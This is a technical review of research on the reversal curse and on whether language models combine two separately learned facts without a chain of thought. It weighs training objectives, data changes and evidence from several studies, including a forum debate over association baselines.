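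An ordinary transformer can therefore store both links, which counts against the architecture being the cause. But the reversed copy puts the description before the name, so the model has trained on the tested direction. It still has to generalize modestly, from reversed text to normal English.

In a test with synthetic biographies, reverse training only partly removed the failure. After reverse training that kept names intact, models gave a person's full name 99.0% of the time when given all six attributes, but 0.0% of the time when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, so training never required the model to produce it from the birth date alone.

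Training on reversed text can also make a model reverse relationships that don't hold both ways, such as that between a parent and a child. When Kitouni and colleagues tested this, models trained on reversed text that wasn't marked as reversed drew the wrong conclusion 44% of the time, for example that B is A's child because A is B's child. Marking the reversed text reduced this to 0%.

### Filling in blanks on the same text

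Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of the training objective in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanks. To fill in a blank, the model reads the words on both sides and then writes the missing words one token at a time. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models both ways on the original celebrity data.

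Llama models support only next-token training, so Lv and colleagues devised BICO, a blank-filling method for them. During training, the model reads the words on both sides of a blank. At test time, it reads from left to right as usual. The table gives exact-match accuracy on facts learned with the name first.

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name (forward) | Name from description (reverse) |
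|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.33% | 0.00% |
| GLM-2B | Blank filling | 72.00% | 88.00% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.00% | 0.00% |
| GLM-10B | Blank filling | 63.33% | 74.00% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.33% | 0.00% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.00% | 71.67% |

The text was the same for both objectives, so the one-directional text can't be the whole cause. The GLM results also show that the fine-tuning objective matters, since these models were pretrained to fill in blanks and still scored zero after next-token fine-tuning.

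Even with blank filling, models that had learned a fact with the description first still failed when they had to supply the description. BICO made the right description more likely than next-token training did, but it had little effect on exact-match accuracy.

Letting a model read in both directions is also not enough to remove the failure. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on artificial pairs of keys and values. Next-token training gave 100% accuracy forward and 0% in reverse. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens gave 21% forward and 22% in reverse, while varying the share at random between none and all of them gave 100% in both directions. They argue that with a fixed share, part of a long name often stays visible, so the model can complete the name from that part and gets no practice at producing the whole name from the description.

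Varying the share also helped with the hard birth-date question. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, models trained this way named the person from the birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% after next-token training. Practice may explain the gain, because random blanks sometimes hide the name and most other details but leave the birth date visible. The comparison with reverse training is loose, though, because that experiment used biographies of 100,000 people.

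### Does the missing name have to be a prediction target?

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the role of practice directly, by controlling which words the model had to predict. Three of their four benchmarks (Nonsense Entities, Fictional Celebrity and Semantic Structure) reuse the nonsense comparisons, invented celebrities and nonsense categories from earlier fine-tuning experiments. The fourth, Simple Reversal, has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Models trained from scratch on 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements and were tested on the other 200.

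All four included many other facts in both orders, so the models had a chance to learn that the relations were reversible. The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masked training. The first, masked language modelling, is the standard fill-in-the-blanks method. In the second, masked fine-tuning, a next-token model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks and then predicts the complete sentence, one token at a time.

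Next-token training scored near 0% on all four benchmarks. The table gives the paper's reversal accuracy on three of them with masked training. The source is the name that came first in training and is the answer to the reverse question.

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
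| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers hid other words but never the source, and accuracy fell to zero. The model could still use the words on both sides of a blank, or see a masked copy first, but it never had to predict the source from the rest of the sentence.

A model that never has to predict a name may be unable to produce it, which could explain the result for masked language modelling. When the researchers never hid the *second* name in a sentence, the model scored 0% at supplying it even in the forward direction. But masked fine-tuning always requires the model to write out the complete sentence, including the source. If the source was visible in the earlier copy, the model could copy it, so it practised writing the name but not recovering it from the other words, and it still failed at reversal.

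The two kinds of masked training can't be ranked from this table because they used different models. On Nonsense Entities and Fictional Celebrity, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, while masked fine-tuning used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 4B. Next-token training used the base version of Gemma-3 4B. The last column is better evidence because the researchers changed only what they hid.

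The successful models had learned more than that two names go together. For example, after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They had also learned something beyond the exact training task, because filling in "___ > B" differs from completing "B < ___".

### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models store a single fact that works in both directions or a separate entry for each. They recorded a layer's neuron activity just before the model answered and measured the cosine distance between pairs of these patterns. This distance depends on the angle between two patterns and is zero when they point the same way.

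If the model stored a single fact for both directions, the patterns for "A > ___" and "B < ___" would be expected to be close together. Averaged over 20 facts, they were far apart after both kinds of masked training. After masked language modelling, the reverse of a fact looked much like an unrelated fact.

Two patterns could be far apart but still have a consistent relationship, so the researchers also looked at the differences between them:

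$$\Delta_{\text{reverse}} = f - f_{\text{reverse}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = f - f_{\text{other}}$$

Here $f$ is the pattern for a fact, $f_{\text{reverse}}$ the pattern for its reverse, and $f_{\text{other}}$ the pattern for some other fact. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe should succeed if reversing a fact always shifts the pattern in a similar way. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from comparisons with unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with comparisons between facts about the same source.

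Both tests are consistent with two stored entries, but neither is strong evidence for them. The model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so the patterns could differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. The probe can also detect only simple shifts, so it might miss a link such as the matrix transposition that another study found between "husband" and "wife". Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a more complex mapping between the two directions.

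### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models are chatbots trained to fill in text after a random share of it has been hidden. To write an answer, they start with all blanks and fill them in over several steps. Researchers often credit this training objective for the models' better performance on reversed facts.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that the training objective is only part of the explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to fill in "___ is B", where the clue is to the right of the blank, but the reverse question is "B is ___", where the clue is to the left. The objective alone doesn't explain why what the model learns with the clue in one position transfers to the other.

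The paper's answer comes from a one-layer model in which the score for the answer A at a blank in position $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i(A) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,x_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the word in position $k$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ is how much the blank draws on that word, and $Y_{A,x_k}$ is how strongly the word supports the answer A. Position affects $\alpha$ but not $Y$. Training on "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the question "B is ___" uses the same number. Next-token training on "A is B" instead increases $Y_{B,A}$ and leaves $Y_{A,B}$ unchanged.

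When one-layer models were trained on texts of four different lengths, masked diffusion models scored between 33.9% and 55.7% in the reverse direction, while next-token models scored 0% every time. Among larger models fine-tuned on parent–child facts in one order, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream scored between 43.7% and 54.0% in reverse, while three next-token models from the Llama and Qwen families scored between 0.5% and 15.9%. The larger models also differ in their pretraining, so the one-layer experiment is the better test of the training objective's effect.

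### What diffusion models still get wrong

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model, on statements such as "A's parent is B" and on a similar set about companies and their chief executives. LLaDA still failed about half of the reversed parent–child questions, which they take as evidence that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse. The table shows its accuracy on four kinds of question.

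| Question | Parent–child | Company–CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, same relation word ("Who is A's parent?", "Who is A's CEO?") | 92.00% | 83.74% |
| Forward, other relation word ("Whose child is A?", "Whose company is A?") | 24.45% | 77.78% |
| Reverse, same relation word ("Whose parent is B?", "What is B CEO of?") | 24.92% | 0.35% |
| Reverse, other relation word ("Who is B's child?", "What is B's company?") | 46.73% | 0.29% |

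The parent–child results don't look much like a reversal failure. "Whose child is A?" goes in the trained direction, from A to B, yet the model did worse on it than on the reverse question, "Who is B's child?" Unfamiliar wording seems to have lowered accuracy at least as much as reversing the order did. The company results are a much clearer case of reversal failure, because rewording the forward question lowered accuracy only a little, while reversing it brought accuracy almost to zero.

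Even so, these results are weak evidence about purely bidirectional training. The model first made three passes over the statements with random words hidden. It then made 50 passes over questions and answers with only the answers hidden, so this second stage trained it to produce B from A but never A from B.

The remedy that He and colleagues propose hides whole names and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises on inverse relations. It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.73% to 49.83%. The 200 reversed facts came from the same 1,513 parent–child pairs, so unless the test left out those 200 pairs, memorizing them could account for the gain.

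### Sentences that add no facts

All of these remedies give the model some practice at recovering A from B. The identity bridge of Ma and colleagues is different because it keeps next-token training and adds sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". (Other researchers first proposed it for two-hop questions.)

Their theorem uses the one-layer model in which ordinary training leaves the wives tied because it favours the weights with the smallest nuclear norm. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the extra sentences matter. It keeps only the part of the weights that distinguishes one couple from another:

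| Possible answer | Alice in question | Bob in question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | $g$ |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The bottom-left 1 is the trained fact that Alice's husband is Bob. The other two 1s come from the identity sentences, which require each name to lead to itself. Nothing in training fixes $g$, the link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm of this table is

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sqrt{3 + g^2 + 2\,|1 - g|}$$

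The norm is about 2.24 with no reverse link ($g = 0$) and 2, its minimum, with a full one ($g = 1$). Without the identity sentences, the two 1s on the diagonal would be zeros and the norm would be $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when there is no reverse link. With the identity sentences, the same bias toward small weights that caused the failure creates the missing link. The full theorem covers two or more couples and shows that the right wife scores higher than every wrong answer.

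As before, the proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Here the assumption also stops the model from answering that Bob's wife is Bob, an error the identity sentences would otherwise encourage by strengthening the link from Bob to himself. Ma and colleagues argue that pretraining gives models roughly such a representation. Their theorem therefore explains how a model could apply a known inverse relation to a new fact, but not how it learns that two relations are inverses.

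### From the theorem to a real model

The plain version of the identity bridge didn't work when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights. The model never learned the reversed facts, and on about 60% of the test questions it gave the husband's own name as his wife's. The theorem's assumption about opposites rules out this error.

Rewording the training sentences improved the results. The model was now trained on statements that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, so the model could infer that they have the same wife. No training sentence mentioned Bob and then Alice.

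With this data, the model correctly answered nearly 50% of the reverse questions about 100 randomly paired couples, averaged over three runs. After training on the forward facts alone, it answered about 0% correctly. Choosing a wife at random would give about 1%, so the result is strong evidence against the strong form in this setup. The researchers got a similar result with parents and children.

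However, the method is fragile. It worked best when the training data repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It was 12% at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names.

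The identity bridge also limits what we can conclude from the masking experiments, which suggest that a model must practise recovering the source from the other name in the sentence. With the identity bridge, Llama-3.2-1B practised writing "Alice" only when her name was already in the question, yet it still learned to name her as Bob's wife about half the time.

### Architecture, objective or data

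The architecture can't be the whole cause, since ordinary transformers can reverse facts after other kinds of training. Kitouni and colleagues also reran their comparison using one architecture for every objective and got consistent results. But the network's design does affect how well a remedy works. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports the effect of changing only how the one-layer diffusion model represents word positions. With ten-token texts, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when the model added position information to each word's representation and 99.8% when it used ALiBi, a method that only adjusts attention according to distance.

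The training objective is the best-supported candidate cause, because switching GLM from next-token prediction to blank filling raised reverse accuracy from 0% to between 74% and 88% on the same text. But Kitouni and colleagues go too far in calling the failure inherent in next-token prediction. The identity bridge reduced it without changing the objective, and Wang and Sun got ordinary transformers to reverse facts by giving each entity its own symbol. Wang and Sun's scores are somewhat inflated, since they trained for three million steps and reported the best test result from any point in training, but the scores are still far too high to be due to chance.

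Under next-token training, the training text largely determines whether a model succeeds, and reversed copies, identity sentences and single-symbol names all helped. But the text is not the whole cause either, because some GLM models succeeded and others failed after training on identical text.

The evidence still supports the conclusion that next-token training on a fact in one order does not usually teach a model the reverse if the names are several tokens long and nothing else in the text connects the two directions. The original experiments met all of these conditions, so their measurements stand, but they don't show that transformers, or even next-token models, can't learn to reverse facts. It is still unknown whether the identity bridge would help a large model with ordinary full names, and the 10% score on three-token names is not encouraging.

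## Do models fail to combine two facts learned in separate documents?

Models failed to combine two facts learned in separate documents when Balesni and colleagues tested them in 2024. They taught four models about the marriages and birthplaces of invented people, and none did better than chance when it had to say immediately where someone's spouse was born. Two attempts to fix this failed. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but several groups have found the same failure in small models trained from scratch on invented facts. Some have also found changes that remove most of it, so it isn't a fixed limit of transformers.

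### 693 couples and 68,580 training examples

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They trained models on both facts in every triplet, always in separate documents. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, both with a worked answer that named the spouse first and with an answer that gave only the city. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets out of training and used them for testing.

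Every item came in 30 wordings, so two facts about each of 693 couples make 41,580 question–answer pairs. Two versions of the two-hop question for each of 450 couples make another 27,000, for a total of 68,580.

The researchers designed the test to limit spurious failures. The 450 worked examples showed the models what a two-hop question looks like, and each test prompt contained 20 more examples from the training data. When the two open models had to answer directly, the researchers also blocked every output except the cities in the test set, so they couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format. To avoid counting spurious successes, the researchers rejected a correct city if the answer also named the spouse, because the model would then have written out the intermediate step.

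The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. After training, they could answer the one-hop questions, and they did well on the held-out two-hop questions when prompted to work step by step. When they were prompted to answer directly, their accuracy was about 0%. Guessing among 243 different cities would give 0.4%, or about one right answer.

The good results with a chain of thought serve as a control because they show that the models had stored both facts in a form they could retrieve.

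### Why shuffled answers make a stricter test

As with the reversal curse, zero accuracy could hide a weak link, which the comparison with shuffled answers can detect. If $q_i$ is a two-hop question, $c_i$ its right answer and $c_{\pi(i)}$ the city it gets after shuffling, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P(c_i \mid q_i) - \log P(c_{\pi(i)} \mid q_i)\right]$$

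$\Delta$ is how much lower the loss is with the right answers than with the shuffled ones. Suppose a model has learned only that the answer is one of 243 cities. It gives each a probability of 1/243, so both losses are 5.49 and $\Delta$ is zero. If training then triples the probability of the right city, to 1/81, accuracy could stay at zero, but the loss on the right answers would fall to 4.39 and the comparison would reveal the link.

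Shuffling also avoids a weakness in Berglund and colleagues' test of the reversal curse, where the random names may have been more probable than the right ones whatever the question. Here the same cities appear in both halves of the comparison, so if a model gives some cities a higher probability whatever the question, that can't create a difference between the two.

Balesni and colleagues found no improvement in loss over the shuffled answers, which supports the strong form for this setup. Average loss can miss rare successes, since two perfectly solved questions out of 243 would change it by only about 0.05, but accuracy would detect them. In a same-document version of the experiment, loss showed a link even when distracting text had reduced accuracy to chance.

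### Were the facts stored in the wrong order?

A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To name the city where Russ's spouse was born without writing out intermediate steps, a model would first have to retrieve the spouse, Hay, and then use Hay to retrieve the city. If it stored the marriage in a later layer than the birthplace, it would retrieve Hay too late to look up the city.

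Balesni and colleagues doubted that the order of the layers could explain a complete failure. If training put each fact in a random layer, the order would be right for about half of the couples, and the models should have answered about 50% of the questions correctly, but they answered almost none.

This argument assumes that the facts are spread over many layers. If each fact is equally likely to go into any of $L$ layers, the chance that the marriage is in an earlier layer than the birthplace is

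$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

If each fact is stored in a random layer, the chance that the marriage is stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace is 47% with 16 layers, 25% with two, and zero if all the facts are in the same layer. The training treated marriages and birthplaces alike, so both could have ended up in the same few layers. A score of zero therefore doesn't by itself rule out the storage explanation.

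The researchers also tested the explanation directly by forcing the models to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces. Accuracy without a chain of thought stayed at chance, which suggests that storing the facts in the right order isn't enough for models to combine them.

Order may still be necessary. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on up to 250,000 invented people and estimated how much information the models had stored. Earlier work had estimated that a transformer can store about two bits per weight. The results fit that figure best if a model that answers two-hop questions directly has to learn each fact twice, once for the first step and once for the second. They suggested that a model using a chain of thought learns each fact only once. In the experiment with the couples,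 marriages were used only in the first step and birthplaces only in the second, so one copy of each fact would be enough if it was in the right place.

The intervention doesn't show whether the later layers could have used what the earlier ones retrieved. The model learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the word "Hay". The two-hop question doesn't contain that word, so an internal representation of Hay has to take its place, and the layers that store the birthplace may not respond to that representation.

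It is also unclear whether successful models identify the bridge entity before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined real facts and found that the final answer can sometimes be read from earlier layers than the bridge entity, more often in longer chains. If successful models work this way, forcing the facts into the expected order may not reproduce what they do.

### An extra loss for representing the spouse

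The second attempted rescue added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $c$ is a weight. The extra term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, is low when the model's internal state matches the bridge entity, so training pushes the model to represent Hay while it processes the question about Russ.

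Balesni and colleagues tried two versions. The first, called a logit lens, predicts a token from an internal state, as the model's final layer would, and rewards the model if that token is "Hay". The second, which they called an embed lens, compares the state with the vector the model uses to read in "Hay". Both comparisons were simple because each name was a single token. The best values of $c$ were 0.01 for the logit lens and 0.1 for the embed lens.

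Neither version raised accuracy on two-hop questions without a chain of thought. The extra loss helps to explain why, since in both versions it reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss was around 10, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000 for the right spouse, and the embed-lens cosine similarity was around 0.2, where a perfect match would be 1.

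This suggests that the models had memorized which spouse to represent for each training question instead of learning to look the spouse up. They had learned the marriage facts for the test couples, since they could answer one-hop questions about them. The result therefore points to a problem with the first step, finding the spouse. Because the models never learned to represent the right spouse in new questions, the experiment can't show whether they could have completed the second step, finding the birthplace.

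Even the evidence about the first step is inconclusive, because a model could represent Hay in a form that neither lens detects. Johnston and colleagues did not find the intermediate person in their models' internal states, including those of models whose behaviour suggested they were chaining facts.

Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra loss rewards a model for representing the bridge entity but not for using it in a second lookup. They suggest a loss that would reward both, but it would need second-order gradients (roughly, the effect of a weight change on another gradient), which are hard to compute when training is spread over many processors.

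Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, later reran both versions of the extra loss, but in the semi-synthetic setup, where the second fact is natural. The table shows accuracy without a chain of thought. The ranges cover the original values of $c$ and a much larger one.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With embed lens | 16–17% | 9–11% |
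| With logit lens | 20–22% | 14–20% |
| With Shi's target | 49% | 41% |

The embed lens again didn't help, and the logit lens helped slightly. Shi's target is the original model's internal state when it processes the bridge entity's name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". The large improvement with this target suggests that the original extra losses failed partly because they pushed the model towards the wrong representation. However, the bridge entities in this test were real things that the models had already learned about, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work for Russ and Hay.

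### Changing the training mixture

The worked examples could themselves have caused the failure. A model that has seen 450 chains of thought might come to depend on writing out the steps, and one that has seen 450 direct answers might just memorize them. Balesni and colleagues checked this by training Llama 3 8B on three mixtures:

| Training data | One-hop questions | Two-hop, with chain of thought | Two-hop, without it |
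|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and both kinds of two-hop example | Learned | High accuracy | Chance |
| Facts and direct two-hop answers | About the same | Much worse | Chance |
| Facts only | About the same | Much worse | Chance |

Removing the examples did not help the model answer directly, so neither kind of example explains the failure. Without worked chains to learn from, the model also did much worse when it could write out the steps, so its success with a chain of thought depended heavily on that training.

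### One pair of relations and two facts per spouse

The experiment used only one pair of relations, marriage and birthplace, so on its own it can't show that models fail to combine other kinds of facts. The model was also trained for only one pass over the data. The data included 30 wordings of each fact, which was enough for the model to learn the facts, but learning to combine them might take longer. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that the number of passes did not explain why the semi-synthetic setup gave better results.

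Another limit is that each spouse appeared in only two facts and at most one two-hop question, whereas real people and places appear in many. The authors cite research on small transformers suggesting that a model needs enough two-hop examples for each fact before it learns to combine facts instead of memorizing answers. Their data had 450 two-hop questions for 1,386 facts, or about one for every three. In the comments on an Alignment Forum post about the work, *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, they suggested that a bridge entity may have to occur in many facts, or in other two-hop questions, before a model can use it to combine facts. They presented this as one idea and said they had no good explanation.

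They also cautioned that facts learned in fine-tuning may differ from facts learned in pretraining. Later studies by other groups address several of these limits, but no single study removes all of them.

### Does the failure recur elsewhere?

The study closest to the original in its choice of facts is a poor test of the claim. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, taught models with 3 to 70 billion weights about invented spouses and where they lived. But they trained each kind of fact into a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, and then combined the adapters. Accuracy stayed below 10% even with a chain of thought. A chain of thought worked well in the original experiment, so combining the adapters is the more likely cause of the low accuracy. The evidence about two synthetic facts in large pretrained models therefore still comes mainly from the original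 four models, all from 2024.

Studies of models trained from scratch are more informative. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used synthetic biographies of 100,000 people, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and gave each person a friend and an enemy so that they could ask two-hop questions, such as the birthday of someone's friend. One group of people appeared only in separate biographies, never in text that combined facts about two people. For this group, a GPT-2 model answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly but 1% of two-hop questions. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights all scored about 1% on two-hop questions.

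This is good evidence that the failure is not limited to fine-tuning. The study also uses different relations and gives each person several facts instead of one or two. But Karmim and colleagues measured only exact-match accuracy, so they can't rule out a weak link that the shuffled loss would detect.

They then tried nine ways of adding text to pretraining, most of which combined facts about the other group of people. The best raised two-hop accuracy on new questions about that group to 76%, but accuracy for the people who appeared only in separate biographies never rose above 2%. In some cases the added text damaged one-hop recall for these people, which fell as low as 37%, so those failures are weaker evidence about whether the model can combine facts. In other cases recall stayed above 80%, but the model still failed almost every two-hop question about them.

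### When the second fact has never been a second step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, identified which of the two facts causes the failure to combine them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 symbols. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions, about seven for every fact used in them. They left 5% of the facts out of these questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

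They also tested a looped version of the network, which passes its internal state through the same layers twice. The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions.

| Was the first fact in two-hop training? | Was the second? | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
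| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary transformer could use a new first fact, but not a second fact that it had only seen alone. The 243 test couples in the original experiment belong in the last row. Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern with their invented people. Without a chain of thought, their models failed if either fact had never appeared in two-hop training in the position the question required.

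These results count against the idea that bridge entities just need to appear in more facts. Zhang and colleagues held out individual facts, not whole entities, so nearly every bridge entity had appeared in many other facts and two-hop questions. The model still couldn't use the held-out facts as a second step. Longer training does seem to matter, because the model learned the training questions quickly but began to answer new ones only much later. That makes the single training pass in the original experiment a more serious limitation, though longer training did not help when the model had seen the second fact only on its own.

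To test what the extra loss had left out, Zhang and colleagues also trained only the upper layers to retrieve the held-out facts from internal states instead of words, without using any new two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. This suggests that a model can fail because its upper layers haven't learned to use the bridge entity, even when the lower layers represent it correctly.

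### Rescues without two-hop examples

The identity bridge, which helped models reverse facts about couples, came from work on two-hop questions. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers on separate synthetic facts and no two-hop questions. The models failed to combine the facts until the researchers added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the equivalent of "Hay is Hay". Accuracy then rose to nearly 100% in the simplest task, but it fell steadily as they increased the number of first-step relations from one to nine. The researchers think the models in the simple task learned a direct link from the first entity to the answer, so this success may not involve two separate steps.

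*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also reports that models similar to GPT-2 succeeded on held-out facts after a change only to the mix of training examples. Karmim and colleagues were therefore too quick to suggest that a model must see an entity in combined facts during pretraining. Their experiments show only that nine kinds of added text weren't enough.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested ordinary and looped transformers on questions whose bridge entity appears in no two-hop training example, as was also true of the 243 test couples. Both types answered almost none of the questions correctly. The earlier success with looping may therefore have depended on the bridge entities appearing in other two-hop questions.

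Zhang and Chen then designed a looped network that turns the bridge entity back into the form of an input word before the second pass, much as a chain of thought would. Two of its three variants answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. But when they were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined because the second step got worse, even though they could still recall both facts.

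## What changes when the two facts share a document or a prompt?

Models can answer some two-hop questions without a chain of thought if they learned both facts from the same document or can read both in the prompt, but not if they learned the facts from separate documents. Success after same-document training is still weak evidence that a model combined the facts, because the model may only have learned which names and cities appear in the same text.

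### Russ, Hay and Showing in one document

Balesni and colleagues used the same invented couples as before, but put each marriage and the spouse's birthplace in the same training document, always with the marriage first. For example, the model learned to respond to "Tell me about Russ" by stating that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The rest of the experiment was unchanged.

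In a second test, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with facts about 11 couples, the one in the question and ten others chosen at random. They put the facts in random order, so Hay's birthplace could come before Russ's marriage. They instructed the model to answer directly, without reasoning.

Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions correctly in both tests. The paper's text describes the two accuracies only as "non-zero".

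### A direct link from Russ to Showing

Balesni and colleagues suggest that same-document training lets a model skip the spouse. When the model reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" and has to predict "Showing", it has already seen "Russ". The training loss for this document therefore includes the term

$$-\log P(e_3 \mid e_1, e_2, \text{the other words so far})$$

where $e_1$ is Russ, $e_2$ is Hay and $e_3$ is Showing. Reducing this term can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing. In separate documents, Russ's name helps to predict only Hay's.

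Because of the reversal curse, this explanation applies only to documents in which the city comes after the first name. Reversing the order of the facts would test it, but the researchers always put the marriage first. If the birthplace came first, next-token training would not train the model to predict "Showing" from "Russ". A model that relied on that direct link should then fall to chance, while one that combined the two facts should still get some answers right.

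Facts in a prompt need a different explanation, since the model hasn't been trained on them. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the task is easier because the model can access both facts at once without retrieving either from its weights. They present both explanations as speculation.

### Bouldering and other people's marriages

Real documents often have other material between two related facts, so the researchers added sentences between them. In one version, these gave irrelevant details about the couple, such as their heights and Russ's love of bouldering. Llama 3 8B did about as well as it had without them.

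In another version, each document covered several couples. It first stated who each person had married and then where each spouse was born. With three other couples in the document, accuracy fell to about 5%, still above chance (0.4%). With ten others, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was lower on the right answers than on random ones. Balesni and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned some two-hop reasoning.

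### Reasoning or association?

A reader disagreed in the comments on a LessWrong forum post announcing a later version of the paper, arguing that the model might have learned only to associate the names and cities in each document. If Russ's document mentions four cities, the model could associate him with all four and sometimes pick the right one. Its accuracy and loss would then both be better than chance, even though it had not worked out whose spouse was born where.

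The reader proposed comparing the model's accuracy with the score from picking at random among the possible answers in the document. The paper doesn't include this baseline, but it is easy to calculate:

| Test | Cities in the text | Score from picking any of them | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same document, one couple | 1 | 100% | Non-zero |
| Same document, three other couples | 4 | 25% | About 5% |
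| Same document, ten other couples | 11 | 9.1% | Chance |
| Prompt, ten other couples | 11 | 9.1% | Non-zero |

When the document mentions only one city, even a perfect score would not show that the model had combined the facts. The scores with three and ten other couples are both below the new baseline. Association alone could therefore account for all of the same-document results. These scores don't rule out reasoning, though, because the baseline assumes that the model remembers exactly which cities were in Russ's document.

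It could also explain the lower loss with ten other couples. Suppose a model gives all 243 cities the same probability, and training then doubles the weight of each of the 11 cities in Russ's document. The loss on the right answer falls from 5.49 to 4.84, even though the model still gives all 11 the same probability.

One author called the objection fair, was sympathetic to the view that same-document success "probably doesn't count as true reasoning", and wished they had included the proposed baseline. This position is weaker than the paper's, which lists same-document training among the conditions in which models succeed at latent two-hop reasoning.

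### A second run with a different seed

The reader then reran the test with three other couples, using one random seed (a number that determines the random choices during training), and got about 25% accuracy. The author replied that results varied a lot between seeds and that the paper's figure was an average over three seeds.

If three runs averaged about 5%, none of them can have scored much above 15%, so the rerun did better than any run in the paper. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since with 243 questions and a true accuracy of 5%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Either the seed had a large effect on what the model learned, or the rerun differed from the original in some other way.

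The reader took the result as evidence of "true" multi-hop reasoning. In the reader's view, training sometimes strengthens a part of the network that combines facts, but more often strengthens one that memorizes answers. The author had already been thinking something similar. The reader also expected a larger and more varied dataset to make success more consistent.

However, a model would also score 25% if it remembered the four cities in each document and picked one at random. The original 5% is just as ambiguous, since a model would score about that much if it did the same for one question in five and guessed on the rest.

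The reader later suggested a better test, counting how often the model's wrong answers come from the same document as the right answer. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for 243 questions if the model gets 25% right.

| Explanation | Right city | Wrong city, same document | City from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the four cities and picks one | 61 | 182 | 0 |
| Combines the facts for a quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest | 61 | 2 | 180 |

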